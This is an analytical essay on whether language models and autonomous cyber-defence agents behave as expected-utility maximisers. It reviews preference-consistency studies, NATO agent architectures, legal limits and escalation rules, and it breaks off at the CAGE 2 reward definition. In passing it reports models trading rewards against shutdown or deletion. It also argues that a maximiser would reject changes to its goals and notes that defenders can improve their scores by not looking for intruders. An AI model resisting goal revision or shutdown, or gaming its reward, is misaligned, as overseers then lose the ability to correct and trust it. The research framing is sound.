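The most direct reply is to fix in advance what utility may depend on. Economists do this when they study shopping and let utility depend only on the goods. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using their theorems to test AI systems. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on fruit on each of two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase |
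|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 5 pears |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 5 apples |

On the first day, the model could have bought five apples for £5 and had money left for more fruit. If it prefers more fruit to less, it must prefer five pears to five apples. Under the same assumption, its purchase on the second day implies the opposite, so no utility function over fruit fits both purchases. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases fits some utility function that increases with the quantity of every good if and only if the record contains no such contradiction, either between two purchases or through a longer chain of them.

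An efficiency index measures how bad a contradiction is by how far the budgets in these comparisons must shrink before it disappears. In the fruit example, they must shrink to half their size, so the index is 0.5. A record without contradictions scores 1.

Expected utility requires more than this, because it also involves beliefs. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay £1 if it rains and tickets that pay £1 if it stays dry. At first it buys more rain tickets than dry tickets, although rain tickets cost twice as much. Later, with the same forecast, it buys more dry tickets when those cost twice as much. If an extra pound is never worth more to a richer buyer than to a poorer one, the first purchase makes sense only for someone who thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only for someone who thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. Andrews adopts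 a general test from the economists Echenique and Saito that detects every contradiction of this kind in a finite set of choices, though a model with terrible aims could still pass it.

Other researchers measure how goal-directed a system is, which makes the question one of degree. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy π. One is to draw a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. The other is to draw the policy itself at random. Their measure is the ratio

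*G*(π) = P(π | optimising a random reward) / P(π | random policy)

If the first route produces π thirty times as often as the second, π's score is 30. A policy that is optimal only for a tailor-made reward function scores low, because few random reward functions lead to it.

Xu and Rivera could not calculate this ratio directly for most systems, so they trained classifiers to estimate it. In small worlds with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether the policy stays in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed tended to avoid doing so and to keep more states within reach. They then ran a similar test on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, using its internal activations. The classifier could distinguish copies fine-tuned with feedback on one token (a word or part of a word) from copies fine-tuned with feedback on all of them. This result shows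 that the classifier can identify how the model was trained, but it does not show that the model pursues a goal.

A third reply is to ask how the system's behaviour would change if its environment did. Jørgensen and colleagues count something as a non-trivial agent only if its policy is rational in every setting they consider and differs between at least two of them. Suppose that isolating a host no longer prevented any damage. A program that minimises expected loss would stop isolating hosts once it learned this, but a program that maximises *U* would continue, because *U* rewards the old behaviour in every environment. The condition is only a minimum, because a policy that changed for no reason would meet it if every outcome had the same utility.

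### What past behaviour can predict

Predicting how a system will act in a new environment is hard even for an observer who already knows that it maximises expected utility. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows this and can see the utility the system gets, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. They then prove which decisions the observer can rule out in a new environment.

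In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. For those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then moves to a population where everyone takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

The observer cannot rule out either treatment, although treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. Of these people, 60% would not have had healthy blood pressure without the drug, and nobody has observed how they respond when they take either treatment. If the AI believes that treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, it values treatment 0 at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and treatment 1 at 0.4. If it believes the opposite, the values are 0.2 and 1. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training.

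The observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative beats it even under the beliefs least favourable to the alternative. Let *q* be the share of training patients with healthy blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, that treatment is worth *q* and treatment 0 is worth 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*), so the observer can rule out treatment 0 when *q* exceeds two-thirds. In general, predictions are better when the new conditions were already common in training.

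Observing the system in several environments can also narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows that part of its environment has changed, and the nature of the change is completely unknown, the observer can't rule out any possibility, no matter how much behaviour has been recorded.

These theorems assume expected-utility maximisation, so they cannot be used to test for it, but they do affect how to interpret the results of such tests. If a utility function fitted in one setting fails to predict choices in another, the system may not be a maximiser, or it may be a maximiser with beliefs that the first setting did not reveal.

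### Whether a model's answers fit one ranking

Saying that a large language model "has a utility function" can mean that its answers fit a single ranking of outcomes, that it weighs outcomes by their probabilities, or that it acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. The first can be true of a model even if the other two are false.

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced what they call utility engineering. They asked LLMs to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model assumes that each utility varies randomly around an average, so a choice is more predictable when the two averages are further apart. If the gap equals one standard deviation of the combined noise in the two utilities, the LLM should choose the option with the higher average about 84% of the time.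 According to Andrews, they found that larger LLMs mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four domains of outcomes. Three concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies. They fitted a separate ranking for each model in each domain and used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. The average accuracy was 0.944 and the lowest of the 28 results was 0.889, so a single ranking describes each model's answers within a domain very well.

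Those choices had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made twenty models carry out, or at least begin, the task they chose. The options included short and long versions of the same chore, Quora-style questions, and professional tasks from 44 occupations. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer of the preference cycles that money pumps exploit. All twenty tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all liked best the questions that invited the sort of text they write when free to write anything.

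The absence of cycles is weak evidence that a model has consistent preferences. If a model chose at random in each of the three comparisons among A, B and C, it would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time. A model with no preferences could therefore score 75% for transitivity.

A stricter test is to change something that should make no difference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with twelve models that chose between investments. An LLM computes a score *u*ᵢ, called a logit, for every possible next token, and normally picks token *i* with probability

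P(*i*) = e^(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*u*ⱼ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is exactly how an economist would describe a chooser with utilities *u*ᵢ and a certain kind of random noise. By itself this is another trivial fit, because it holds for any logits. The substantive question is whether the utilities stay the same when only the presentation changes.

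The models' preferences were only partly consistent. The models almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and no more risk, and their rankings contained almost no cycles. But moving an option to another position on the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects alter the choice mainly when the model is close to indifferent, but someone who delegates many close decisions to such a model would still have reason to worry about them.

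Andrews reports that in an older experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its choices appeared almost perfectly consistent, with an average efficiency index above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. However, each problem involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so the experiment had little chance of detecting contradictions.

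The evidence is weaker for moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of short moral dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices in 36 of the 60 pairings of model and set. The model followed its ranking decisively, with probabilities of at least 90%, in only 8 of those 36. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6.

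In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) report the least favourable results. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game where picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Each model played 50 times at each level. The researchers looked for choices that changed substantially as the level rose, either smoothly or at a clear threshold. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version met this standard. Another 17 showed weaker trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

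This result is weaker evidence against utility maximisation than it first appears. A model whose utility depends only on points should pick 3 at every severity, and Mikaelson and colleagues would record no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 always took the points when the threat was shutdown but gave them up at any severity of deletion above zero. A utility function can represent those values, though they would be odd. The more relevant finding is that choices changed irregularly as the level rose in 22 of the 48 combinations, although with 50 answers per level some of this irregularity may be chance.

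These studies suggest that models, especially more capable ones, are consistent in simple choices between two clear options. They become less consistent when researchers vary the order or severity of the options, or the other options on the list.

### Whether a model weighs probabilities

A ranking of outcomes does not settle how to choose between gambles, so tests of expected utility need choices whose results are uncertain.

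In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders and counted a change of answer as a violation. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering violated the axioms less often than models that did not. But in the continuity and independence tests, the prompts told the models to maximise money. Passing those tests shows that a model can follow this instruction, but gives little evidence of what it prefers when nobody gives it a goal.

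Tak and colleagues then looked closely at one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. They offered it either a certain sum *S* or a probability *p* of a larger sum *G*. It switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where *pG* overtook *S*. They also fitted a curve for the weight the model gives to each probability:

*w*(*p*) = exp[−β(−ln *p*)^α]

If α and β are both 1, *w*(*p*) = *p*, as expected utility requires. The fitted curve was close to this. People's choices often fit a curve that gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

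This is good evidence for one model in one kind of task. The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. If it prefers the known chance whichever side of the unknown bet it is offered, no single probability of winning that bet can explain its choices, as with Ellsberg's urn. Its choices were also easy to change with a prompt. When told to act frightened, it refused almost every gamble.

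One published example raises doubts about whether a model's written reasoning determines its choice. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the model wrote at length that it could not receive money and should say it was indifferent, but then chose the $30.

Maximising expected utility also requires coherent probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, it should be willing to pay £1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay £1. Andrews cites several studies that found incoherent probabilities in LLMs, even in models that reason at length. One of them, by Chadwick and colleagues (2025), constructed Dutch books and money pumps that exploit such inconsistencies.

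The most informative test of this kind uses medical decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort on cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The model estimated the probability of illness in one prompt, and in another it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals best explained its decisions.

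Suppose, for example, that a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. With a probability of illness *p*, the expected costs are:

- Diagnose: 1 − *p*
- Rule out: 4*p*
- Defer: 0.5

A model with these losses should rule out the illness when *p* is below 0.125, diagnose it when *p* is above 0.5, and defer in between. If it diagnoses at 0.3 and defers at 0.7, these losses do not explain its behaviour.

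With the best-fitting costs, each model's decisions matched expected-cost minimisation in 61% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt also stated a probability, even one the model itself had estimated earlier, the range rose to 85% to 100%. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort went from 75% to 100%. The models therefore apply a stated probability much more reliably than one they have to infer from the case. Some of the original consistency is also weak evidence of expected-cost minimisation, because in some tasks the models nearly always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero fits that behaviour almost regardless of the probabilities.

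In expected-utility theory, learning a probability changes an agent's beliefs but not its utilities. Yamin and colleagues found that putting a probability in the prompt changed both for the models they tested, which acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also tried to predict how much the true probabilities would reduce each model's losses. Predictions that changed only the beliefs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions, while predictions that also used the changed utilities had a correlation of 0.75. A utility function can therefore describe a model's decisions with or without the probability in the prompt, but the two cases require different functions.

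The models were also poor at describing their own trade-offs. The costs they reported explained only 24% to 60% of their decisions.

### Whether the fitted utility drives conduct

Arguments that a maximiser will seek power or resist correction depend on the system acting because of the results it expects, which consistent answers to a survey are not enough to show. Zhou and Ackerman tested directly for this behaviour, using the utilities they had fitted.

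Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. One version promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two entries without seeing the promises. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the model should have produced better entries for the outcomes it ranked highly.

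Promising the models an outcome they preferred did not reliably improve their entries. Across 8,400 pairs of entries, excluding ties, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, and the confidence interval included 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The promise of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no promised outcome.

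The models were not already writing as well as they could, and the judges could recognise better work. Urging a model to do its best improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the entries written with this encouragement won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the models did not believe the sponsor would pay. Even a perfect maximiser would ignore a promise it considered empty. Promises to fund something harmful made the writing worse, which suggests that the models were not ignoring the sponsor. But their training against helping with harmful projects could produce this effect whether or not they believed the promise. The experiment therefore shows that the fitted utilities did not motivate better writing, but not whether they would influence the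 models' behaviour if the consequences were more believable.

A similar gap appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions with their choices in three social dilemmas, where a player's interests can conflict with those of others. The answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than the choices did. Preferences inferred from play in one game helped predict choices in another, so observed choices were a better guide to later choices than the answers were.

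Models' preferences sometimes carry over to their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the models' choices determined what they worked on, but the models only had to pick between two tasks and did not have to do anything else to obtain the one they preferred.

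The main findings, sorted by the claim they bear on, are:

| Claim | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Answers fit one ranking | Zhou and Ackerman: 94% of unseen choices predicted. Wang and colleagues: fewer cycles in more capable models | *Do large language models rank moral values?*: no single ranking in 24 of 60 cases. Buchanan and Foster: irrelevant options and list position matter |
| Choices weigh probabilities | Tak and colleagues: nearly correct weights in one model. Yamin and colleagues: 85–100% consistency with a stated probability | Tak and colleagues: strong dislike of unknown odds. Yamin and colleagues: 61–82% without a stated probability, and costs that shift with the prompt |
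| Fitted utility drives conduct | *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*: choices in one game help predict another | Zhou and Ackerman: no reliable incentive effect in any of 28 combinations |

There is fairly strong evidence that models give consistent answers, and more capable models seem to be more consistent. Consistent answers do not establish that the models are expected-utility maximisers in the sense that worries people about AI safety, since the one direct test of incentives found no effect. That test left out the most capable models because of their cost, and it used writing competitions, which are very different from long tasks, including cyber tests, in which an agent has to choose its own steps.

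Developers could also make models fit the theory better. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Andrews suggests penalising contradictions during training, which would need no human judgments because the contradictions are visible in the model's answers. Either method could give a model a more stable utility function for the kinds of choice it meets in training. Developers would still have to check whether the model acts on that function in its ordinary work, where it isn't given a list of options.

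## The definition in writing on autonomous cyber agents

Programs that defend or attack computer networks act on incomplete information against opponents who adapt, and writers on such programs have borrowed the textbook's account of rational agents. An early example is a paper by Alessandro Guarino, of the Italian firm StudioAG, in the *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings*, published by NATO CCD COE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

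Guarino, paraphrasing Russell and Norvig, calls an agent rational if it selects the action expected to maximise its "performance measure, or utility function". Russell and Norvig distinguish the performance measure from the utility function, so a program can choose correctly by its own utility function and still choose badly by its owner's performance measure. Guarino's wording equates the two, which excludes this possibility.

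### Six traits

Guarino then defines an autonomous intelligent agent by six traits. The first four come from a 1996 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser:

1. It belongs to a particular environment, and outside it may be useless or not an agent at all.
2. It senses that environment and acts on it.
3. It pursues a goal.
4. It keeps acting over time.
5. It has an internal model of its environment, including its goal, and a performance measure or utility function that expresses its preferences.
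6. It can learn, and can change its model of the world and possibly its goals and preferences.

This is much stricter than the textbook's definition of an agent. The two-square vacuum cleaner doesn't meet Guarino's definition because it has no internal model and can't learn. His own example of a program that doesn't qualify is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. He says Stuxnet had no representation of its environment, did not act continuously over time, could not learn, and did not evaluate targets for itself, because its programmers had fixed the selection criteria in advance.

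None of this makes Stuxnet irrational by the textbook's standard. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that analysts programmed it with precise knowledge of where it would operate. A fixed program can do very well in an environment its designers already know, though learning becomes necessary when they don't know it.

### Precise goals and changeable goals

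Guarino expects an autonomous agent to be hard to command because its creators may not know in advance exactly what it will do. Commanders would therefore control it mainly by stating its objectives precisely before the mission, much as an officer briefs a unit. Guarino leaves open whether they should also be able to send it new orders, or order it to destroy itself, once it is running.

The sixth trait undermines this kind of control. If the agent can change its goals, a precise briefing determines only its initial goals. The problem is worse if the utility function is also the performance measure, because the agent can then rewrite the standard for judging it. Russell and Norvig avoid this by giving a learning agent a fixed standard that it can't adjust.

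An expected-utility maximiser would not normally choose to change its goals. Suppose the host-isolation program, which assigns a loss of 20 to isolating the host and 100 to a breach, considers reducing the loss for a breach to 50. The probability of a breach above which it isolates the host would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. At a probability of 0.30, the revised program would wait. By the present program's utilities, waiting has an expected loss of 30 and isolating the host a loss of only 20, so the present program has a reason to reject the revision. A change of goals would have to come from the agent's controllers, or from a learning process that the agent's choices don't govern.

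Guarino's later position paper, *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, reduces the tension. Guarino still wants the agent to be able to change its targeting, but only "in accordance with the brief", and expects its controllers to be able to send it a new agenda during the mission. On this reading, people set the brief and the agent revises only the intermediate goals that serve it. For example, a network's owner could fix the aim of minimising losses and leave the program to decide which hosts to watch. If the program learned that an outage costs the owner 30 rather than 20, it would correct its estimate without changing its aim.

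That seems the best way to reconcile the sixth trait with control, but it requires a brief that makes clear which revisions it permits, and someone other than the agent to check the revisions.

### The NATO reference architecture

Guarino later helped write a much more detailed design. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) reports a NATO research group's work on software that would defend military computers. A reference architecture is a general plan that several organisations can follow to build their own versions. The group assumes that malware has entered the computers of a vehicle or drone, that communications are unreliable, and that nobody on board has the time or skill to deal with the malware.

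Kott and colleagues derive the architecture from Russell and Norvig and use the same vocabulary of percepts, actions and states. The agent chooses what to do as follows:

1. It estimates the current state of the world from what it senses.
2. A planning component lists the actions that are feasible in that state.
3. For each action, it predicts the states that might follow, possibly with their probabilities.
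4. It repeats this from each predicted state, which produces a tree of plans. The tree can grow exponentially, so the planner has to cut branches.
5. As each plan is ready, the planner passes it to an action-selection component, which compares the predicted states with the agent's goals and chooses a plan.

In one example, the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed unexpectedly, and the agent detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. The feasible actions might be to do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system.

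A goal in this design is a function that gives each future state a degree of fulfilment, so it is more informative than the yes-or-no goals of classical planning. The agent may have several goals at once, such as keeping information intact, protecting the crew and achieving the tactical objective, and their relative importance may change with the state of the mission.

If the planner supplies probabilities, and the agent combines its goals by weighting them, the score of a plan is

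Σₛ P(*s* | plan) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ(*s*)

where *g*ᵢ(*s*) is the degree to which state *s* fulfils goal *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that goal. This is expected utility, with the inner sum as the utility function. Kott and colleagues do not commit themselves to this formula, but their design has a place for each of its parts.

In an invented example, the weights are 0.8 for integrity and 0.2 for the mission when the vehicle is parked, and the reverse when it is in combat.

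| Plan | Expected integrity | Expected mission success | Score when parked | Score in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the computers and clean them | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Restore the changed file | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The agent shuts the computers down when the vehicle is parked and restores the file when it is in combat.

Changing the weights this way is compatible with maximising expected utility if the state of the mission is part of the outcome. A single utility function can then value integrity more in a parked vehicle than in a fighting one. But the agent has to use the weights that will apply when the results of its action arrive. Suppose cleaning the computers takes an hour and there is an even chance of combat during that time. Averaging the two scores gives 0.575 for shutting down and 0.80 for restoring the file, so a maximiser restores the file. An agent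 using only its current weights would shut down, and might then face an attack with the computers off.

### Where the architecture departs from maximisation

Kott and colleagues suggest comparing plans by efficacy, speed and risk, but don't specify how to combine the three. An expected-utility calculation already accounts for speed and risk, because they affect which outcomes occur and how probable they are. An agent that calculated expected utilities and then deducted something for risk would either count the same dangers twice or be following a rule more like Buchak's. If the agent had no way to weigh the criteria against each other, it might, like the hospital program, be unable to rank two plans.

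The probabilities are also optional. Without them the agent can't calculate an expectation, so it would need some other rule, such as choosing the plan with the best worst case.

In an urgent situation, the agent takes one of the first plans the planner produces. This resembles satisficing, though Kott and colleagues do not state how good the plan must be. Taking an early plan can still be the best policy for a machine with little time.

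The chapter on learning, which Kott wrote with Guarino, sketches both approaches. In one, the agent's target is a result worth at least 0.75. It finds a past episode that began with the same actions as its own recent ones and ended with a value of 0.83, so it copies the remaining steps without looking for anything better. In the other, a neural network predicts values of 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79 for three possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

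Kott and Guarino give a simple illustration of where these values could come from, though they say it would not really work. Experts assign each percept a number for how strongly it indicates enemy activity, and the agent adds up the numbers and treats the total as a loss. An agent that stopped looking for intruders would receive fewer signs of them, so its score would improve while the network became less safe. Scoring a vacuum cleaner by the dirt it collects has the same flaw.

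Kott and Guarino write that whether the agent should be able to change its original goal is an open question, and they suggest this part of the design as a suitable place for ethical and legal guidelines. They say the agent could be set not to learn during a mission, to learn only in order to report what it finds, or to learn freely, with its goals and policies changing as it goes. They also point out that training produces a different agent, so developers would need new ways to certify it.

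The architecture gives people some control after deployment. If the agent finds a suspicious application, it can ask its command centre whether to delete it, and it follows the answer if it can. If no answer comes, it decides for itself. The agent defers because its instructions require it to, and only while communications work, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, which defers because it is uncertain what the person wants.

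### Tools and their effects

International lawyers use "autonomous" more loosely than Guarino does. Haataja defines autonomy as the ability to pursue a goal in an environment without direct or real-time human control. Autonomy in this sense is a kind of control that people exercise in advance. The system doesn't have to learn, so Stuxnet and many firewalls qualify.

Tim McFarland defends a similar view in NATO CCDCOE's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). He argues that the people who wrote a program's instructions made the choice earlier, even if the program seems to choose when it meets a condition and carries out the matching instruction. Haataja concludes that such software is a tool, and adds that it can't decide its ultimate goals as humans can.

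In 2013 Guarino proposed that any future treaty should require identifying marks in the code of software that makes its own decisions. He also thought it reasonable to treat such software as a "state agent", a term lawyers use for someone whose conduct counts as the conduct of a state. But "agent" has a different meaning in AI. Russell and Norvig apply the word even to a clock, so meeting their definition is no reason to give software a legal status.

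The tool view is more persuasive, and it would hold even if software could choose its own goals, because a state would still have decided to deploy the software. Ann Väljataga and Rain Liivoja, who edited the NATO CCDCOE volume, argue that people, states and international organisations have the legal duties, so the question is whether they can comply with the law while using an autonomous system, rather than whether the system can comply.

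Machine learning makes this harder in practice. Haataja argues that people still set a system's high-level goal even when the system works out its own steps. People do assign the goal, but a trained agent may pursue a different one, like the agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The state would still be responsible for the software, even if it had misunderstood how the software would behave.

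A state can break international law through effects it did not intend. According to Haataja, most states judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its scale and effects, and an operation can violate another state's sovereignty by accident. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs, however, requires an intention to coerce. States disagree about how serious the effects must be to violate sovereignty. The positions of France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems does, while New Zealand says that not every intrusion does.

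Haataja therefore advises states to consider the effects they expect and the unintended ones they could foresee, to test the software thoroughly, and to limit how long it runs and how far it can spread.

An action can be rational under the textbook definition and still be unlawful, because the definition depends on the action's expected results, whereas a state may have to answer for the actual ones. Suppose a defensive measure has a 1% chance of damaging equipment in a neighbouring country each time a state uses it. Each use might be rational by the state's own performance measure, but over 200 independent uses the chance of causing damage at least once is about 87%, and the low risk of each use would not make that damage lawful.

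Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Väljataga and Liivoja expect that operators whose autonomous systems cause harm will more often have been negligent or reckless, and they think international criminal law is poorly suited to such cases.

### Legal limits as costs or constraints

A designer could add a penalty for each breach of the law to the agent's utility function. But a large enough stake would outweigh any finite penalty, as it would a bonus for obeying shutdown instructions.

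A fixed constraint removes forbidden actions before the agent compares the rest. The agent then maximises expected utility over the remaining actions. It can still be rational by Russell and Norvig's definition, because what is rational depends partly on which actions the agent can perform.

Kott and colleagues use constraints of this kind. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a military force may act, govern destructive actions such as deleting or quarantining software. The agent may take these actions only on the computer it runs on. Within those limits, it weighs the risk of breaking a friendly system against the harm the enemy could do if the agent did not act. Confining the agent to its own side's computers also avoids most of the difficulties that Haataja raises, since those concern effects in other states.

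Operational limits can also be treated as either costs or constraints. According to *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), defenders trained without constraints discover powerful actions but do not learn to stay within the budget for using them.

Fixed constraints work best for flat prohibitions, and some legal rules require a judgement instead. Haataja imagines a defensive program called Chaos that can respond to an attack by disrupting computers in another state. To use force lawfully in self-defence, Chaos would have to:

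- establish which state was responsible
- decide whether the attack was serious enough to count as an armed attack
- determine that blocking the traffic or negotiating would not be enough
- keep its response proportionate

Designers could program some of this from technical information, but other parts depend on politics and strategy, which Haataja considers unsuitable for coding.

The rules that apply to a cyber operation can also depend on its consequences. Jody Prescott, writing about military commanders in the 2013 NATO CCD COE proceedings, argues that the law of armed conflict probably applies when injury or physical damage is foreseeable, while national rules of engagement govern minor interference with data. One operation may involve both, and Prescott expects commanders to depend on automated decisions that have to satisfy both sets of rules very quickly.

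Judging proportionality means weighing harms against benefits, which an expected-utility maximiser can do only if it is given the weights. Someone with the authority to decide how much harm to others is acceptable has to supply them, and may not be able to do so before knowing the circumstances. A sensible division of labour would be to build prohibitions in as constraints, let the agent optimise within them, and leave decisions about force against another state to people.

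### Defence at machine speed

Leaving decisions to people takes time. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, although regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. They call this mismatch the "governance latency gap". They propose that people exercise their authority when they design the system, because they can't approve each action as it happens. They say that systems that choose their responses fully independently are still largely conceptual, but that existing tools already respond automatically and adapt to some extent.

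The proposed "autonomy envelope" lists what the system may do without approval. In a power grid, the system might be allowed to isolate part of the network or filter traffic, but never to alter the safety logic of the equipment that protects power lines. The envelope also limits how long automatic measures last and specifies a safe state to return to if something fails.

Even a permitted action may need human approval. The system must escalate if

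*t* > *T*, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

where *t* is the time elapsed, externality is the effect on outside parties, and the symbols on the right are limits that people set in advance. Any one condition is enough. Suppose the system is 99% confident of an attack and the risk to its own grid is tiny, but the response would disrupt a neighbouring operator. An expected-utility calculation might allow the benefits to outweigh the disruption, whereas this rule requires the system to request authorisation or switch to a mode with fewer powers.

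A list of forbidden actions would not be enough on its own. A maximiser that is forbidden to block a neighbour's traffic has no reason to avoid a permitted action with the same result, such as isolating the part of the network that carries that traffic. The limit on externality applies to both actions if the system predicts their effects correctly.

Setting the limits still requires a trade-off. If they are too strict, the system will keep asking people who can't answer in time, and if they are too loose, it will act when it should have asked. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest measuring both kinds of error. Designers still have to weigh the harm from each kind, but they can do so beforehand, with regulators involved, and the system can't revise their decision during an attack.

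Yazdinejad and colleagues also argue that autonomous defence challenges existing rules because sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent. Haataja's analysis suggests that they overstate the problem, since a state can violate sovereignty without intending to. Their point about private companies is stronger, because companies will run most of these defences, while the United Nations norms on cyber conduct concern actions attributable to states. The G7 and the OECD have principles for trustworthy AI, but these don't specify what an automated defender may do in the milliseconds before anyone can review its actions.

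Because nobody can follow such decisions in real time, Yazdinejad and colleagues want systems to keep protected records that link each event to the inputs, the assessment and the action, so that outsiders can reconstruct what happened. An agent that calculates expected utilities explicitly would suit such an audit. If the host-isolation program waited and a breach followed, its record would show a probability of 0.15 and a loss of 100. An investigator could then ask whether the estimate was careless, whether the owner had set the loss too low, or whether the decision was sound and the network was unlucky. A neural network that goes straight from alerts to actions might record neither number.

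## Network defence as reward maximisation

Most research on autonomous network defence trains neural networks of this kind. A blue agent, the defender, plays many thousands of rounds against a red agent, the attacker, in a simulated network, and learns from a reward function that assigns a number to each kind of loss. Someone must therefore decide how much each of the agent's goals should count before training starts, a decision the NATO architecture could leave open.

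### The CAGE 2 network

A standard test is the second challenge in a series called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE), which runs on a simulator called CybORG. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe its design and the competition built on it. The network belongs to a factory and has 13 machines:

- five ordinary hosts in the user subnet
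- three servers and the defender's own machine in the enterprise subnet
- three hosts in the operational subnet, along with the operational server that the factory depends on

The red agent starts each round in control of one user host, and the blue agent can't evict it from there. The red agent aims to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

The blue agent doesn't see which machines the red agent controls. At each step it receives 52 bits, four for each machine, describing the machine's apparent condition and any signs of the attacker. It then chooses one of 145 actions, most of which combine a type of action with a target. It can:

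- do nothing
- monitor the whole network, or analyse one machine closely
- place a decoy service on a machine to slow the attacker down
- remove the attacker from a machine, which works only if the attacker has not yet gained full control of it
- restore a machine to a clean state, which works even then but interrupts the machine's service

This is a POMDP in which the hidden state is the true condition of the network. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states an assumption the model needs, that the attacker is part of the environment. The blue agent can treat the attacker this way as long as the attacker follows fixed rules, as it does in CAGE 2. The benchmark has three scripted red agents: one goes directly for the operational server, one explores the network methodically, and one does nothing,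 to test whether the defender can recognise that there is no threat.

### What the reward decides

The blue agent's reward at each step is

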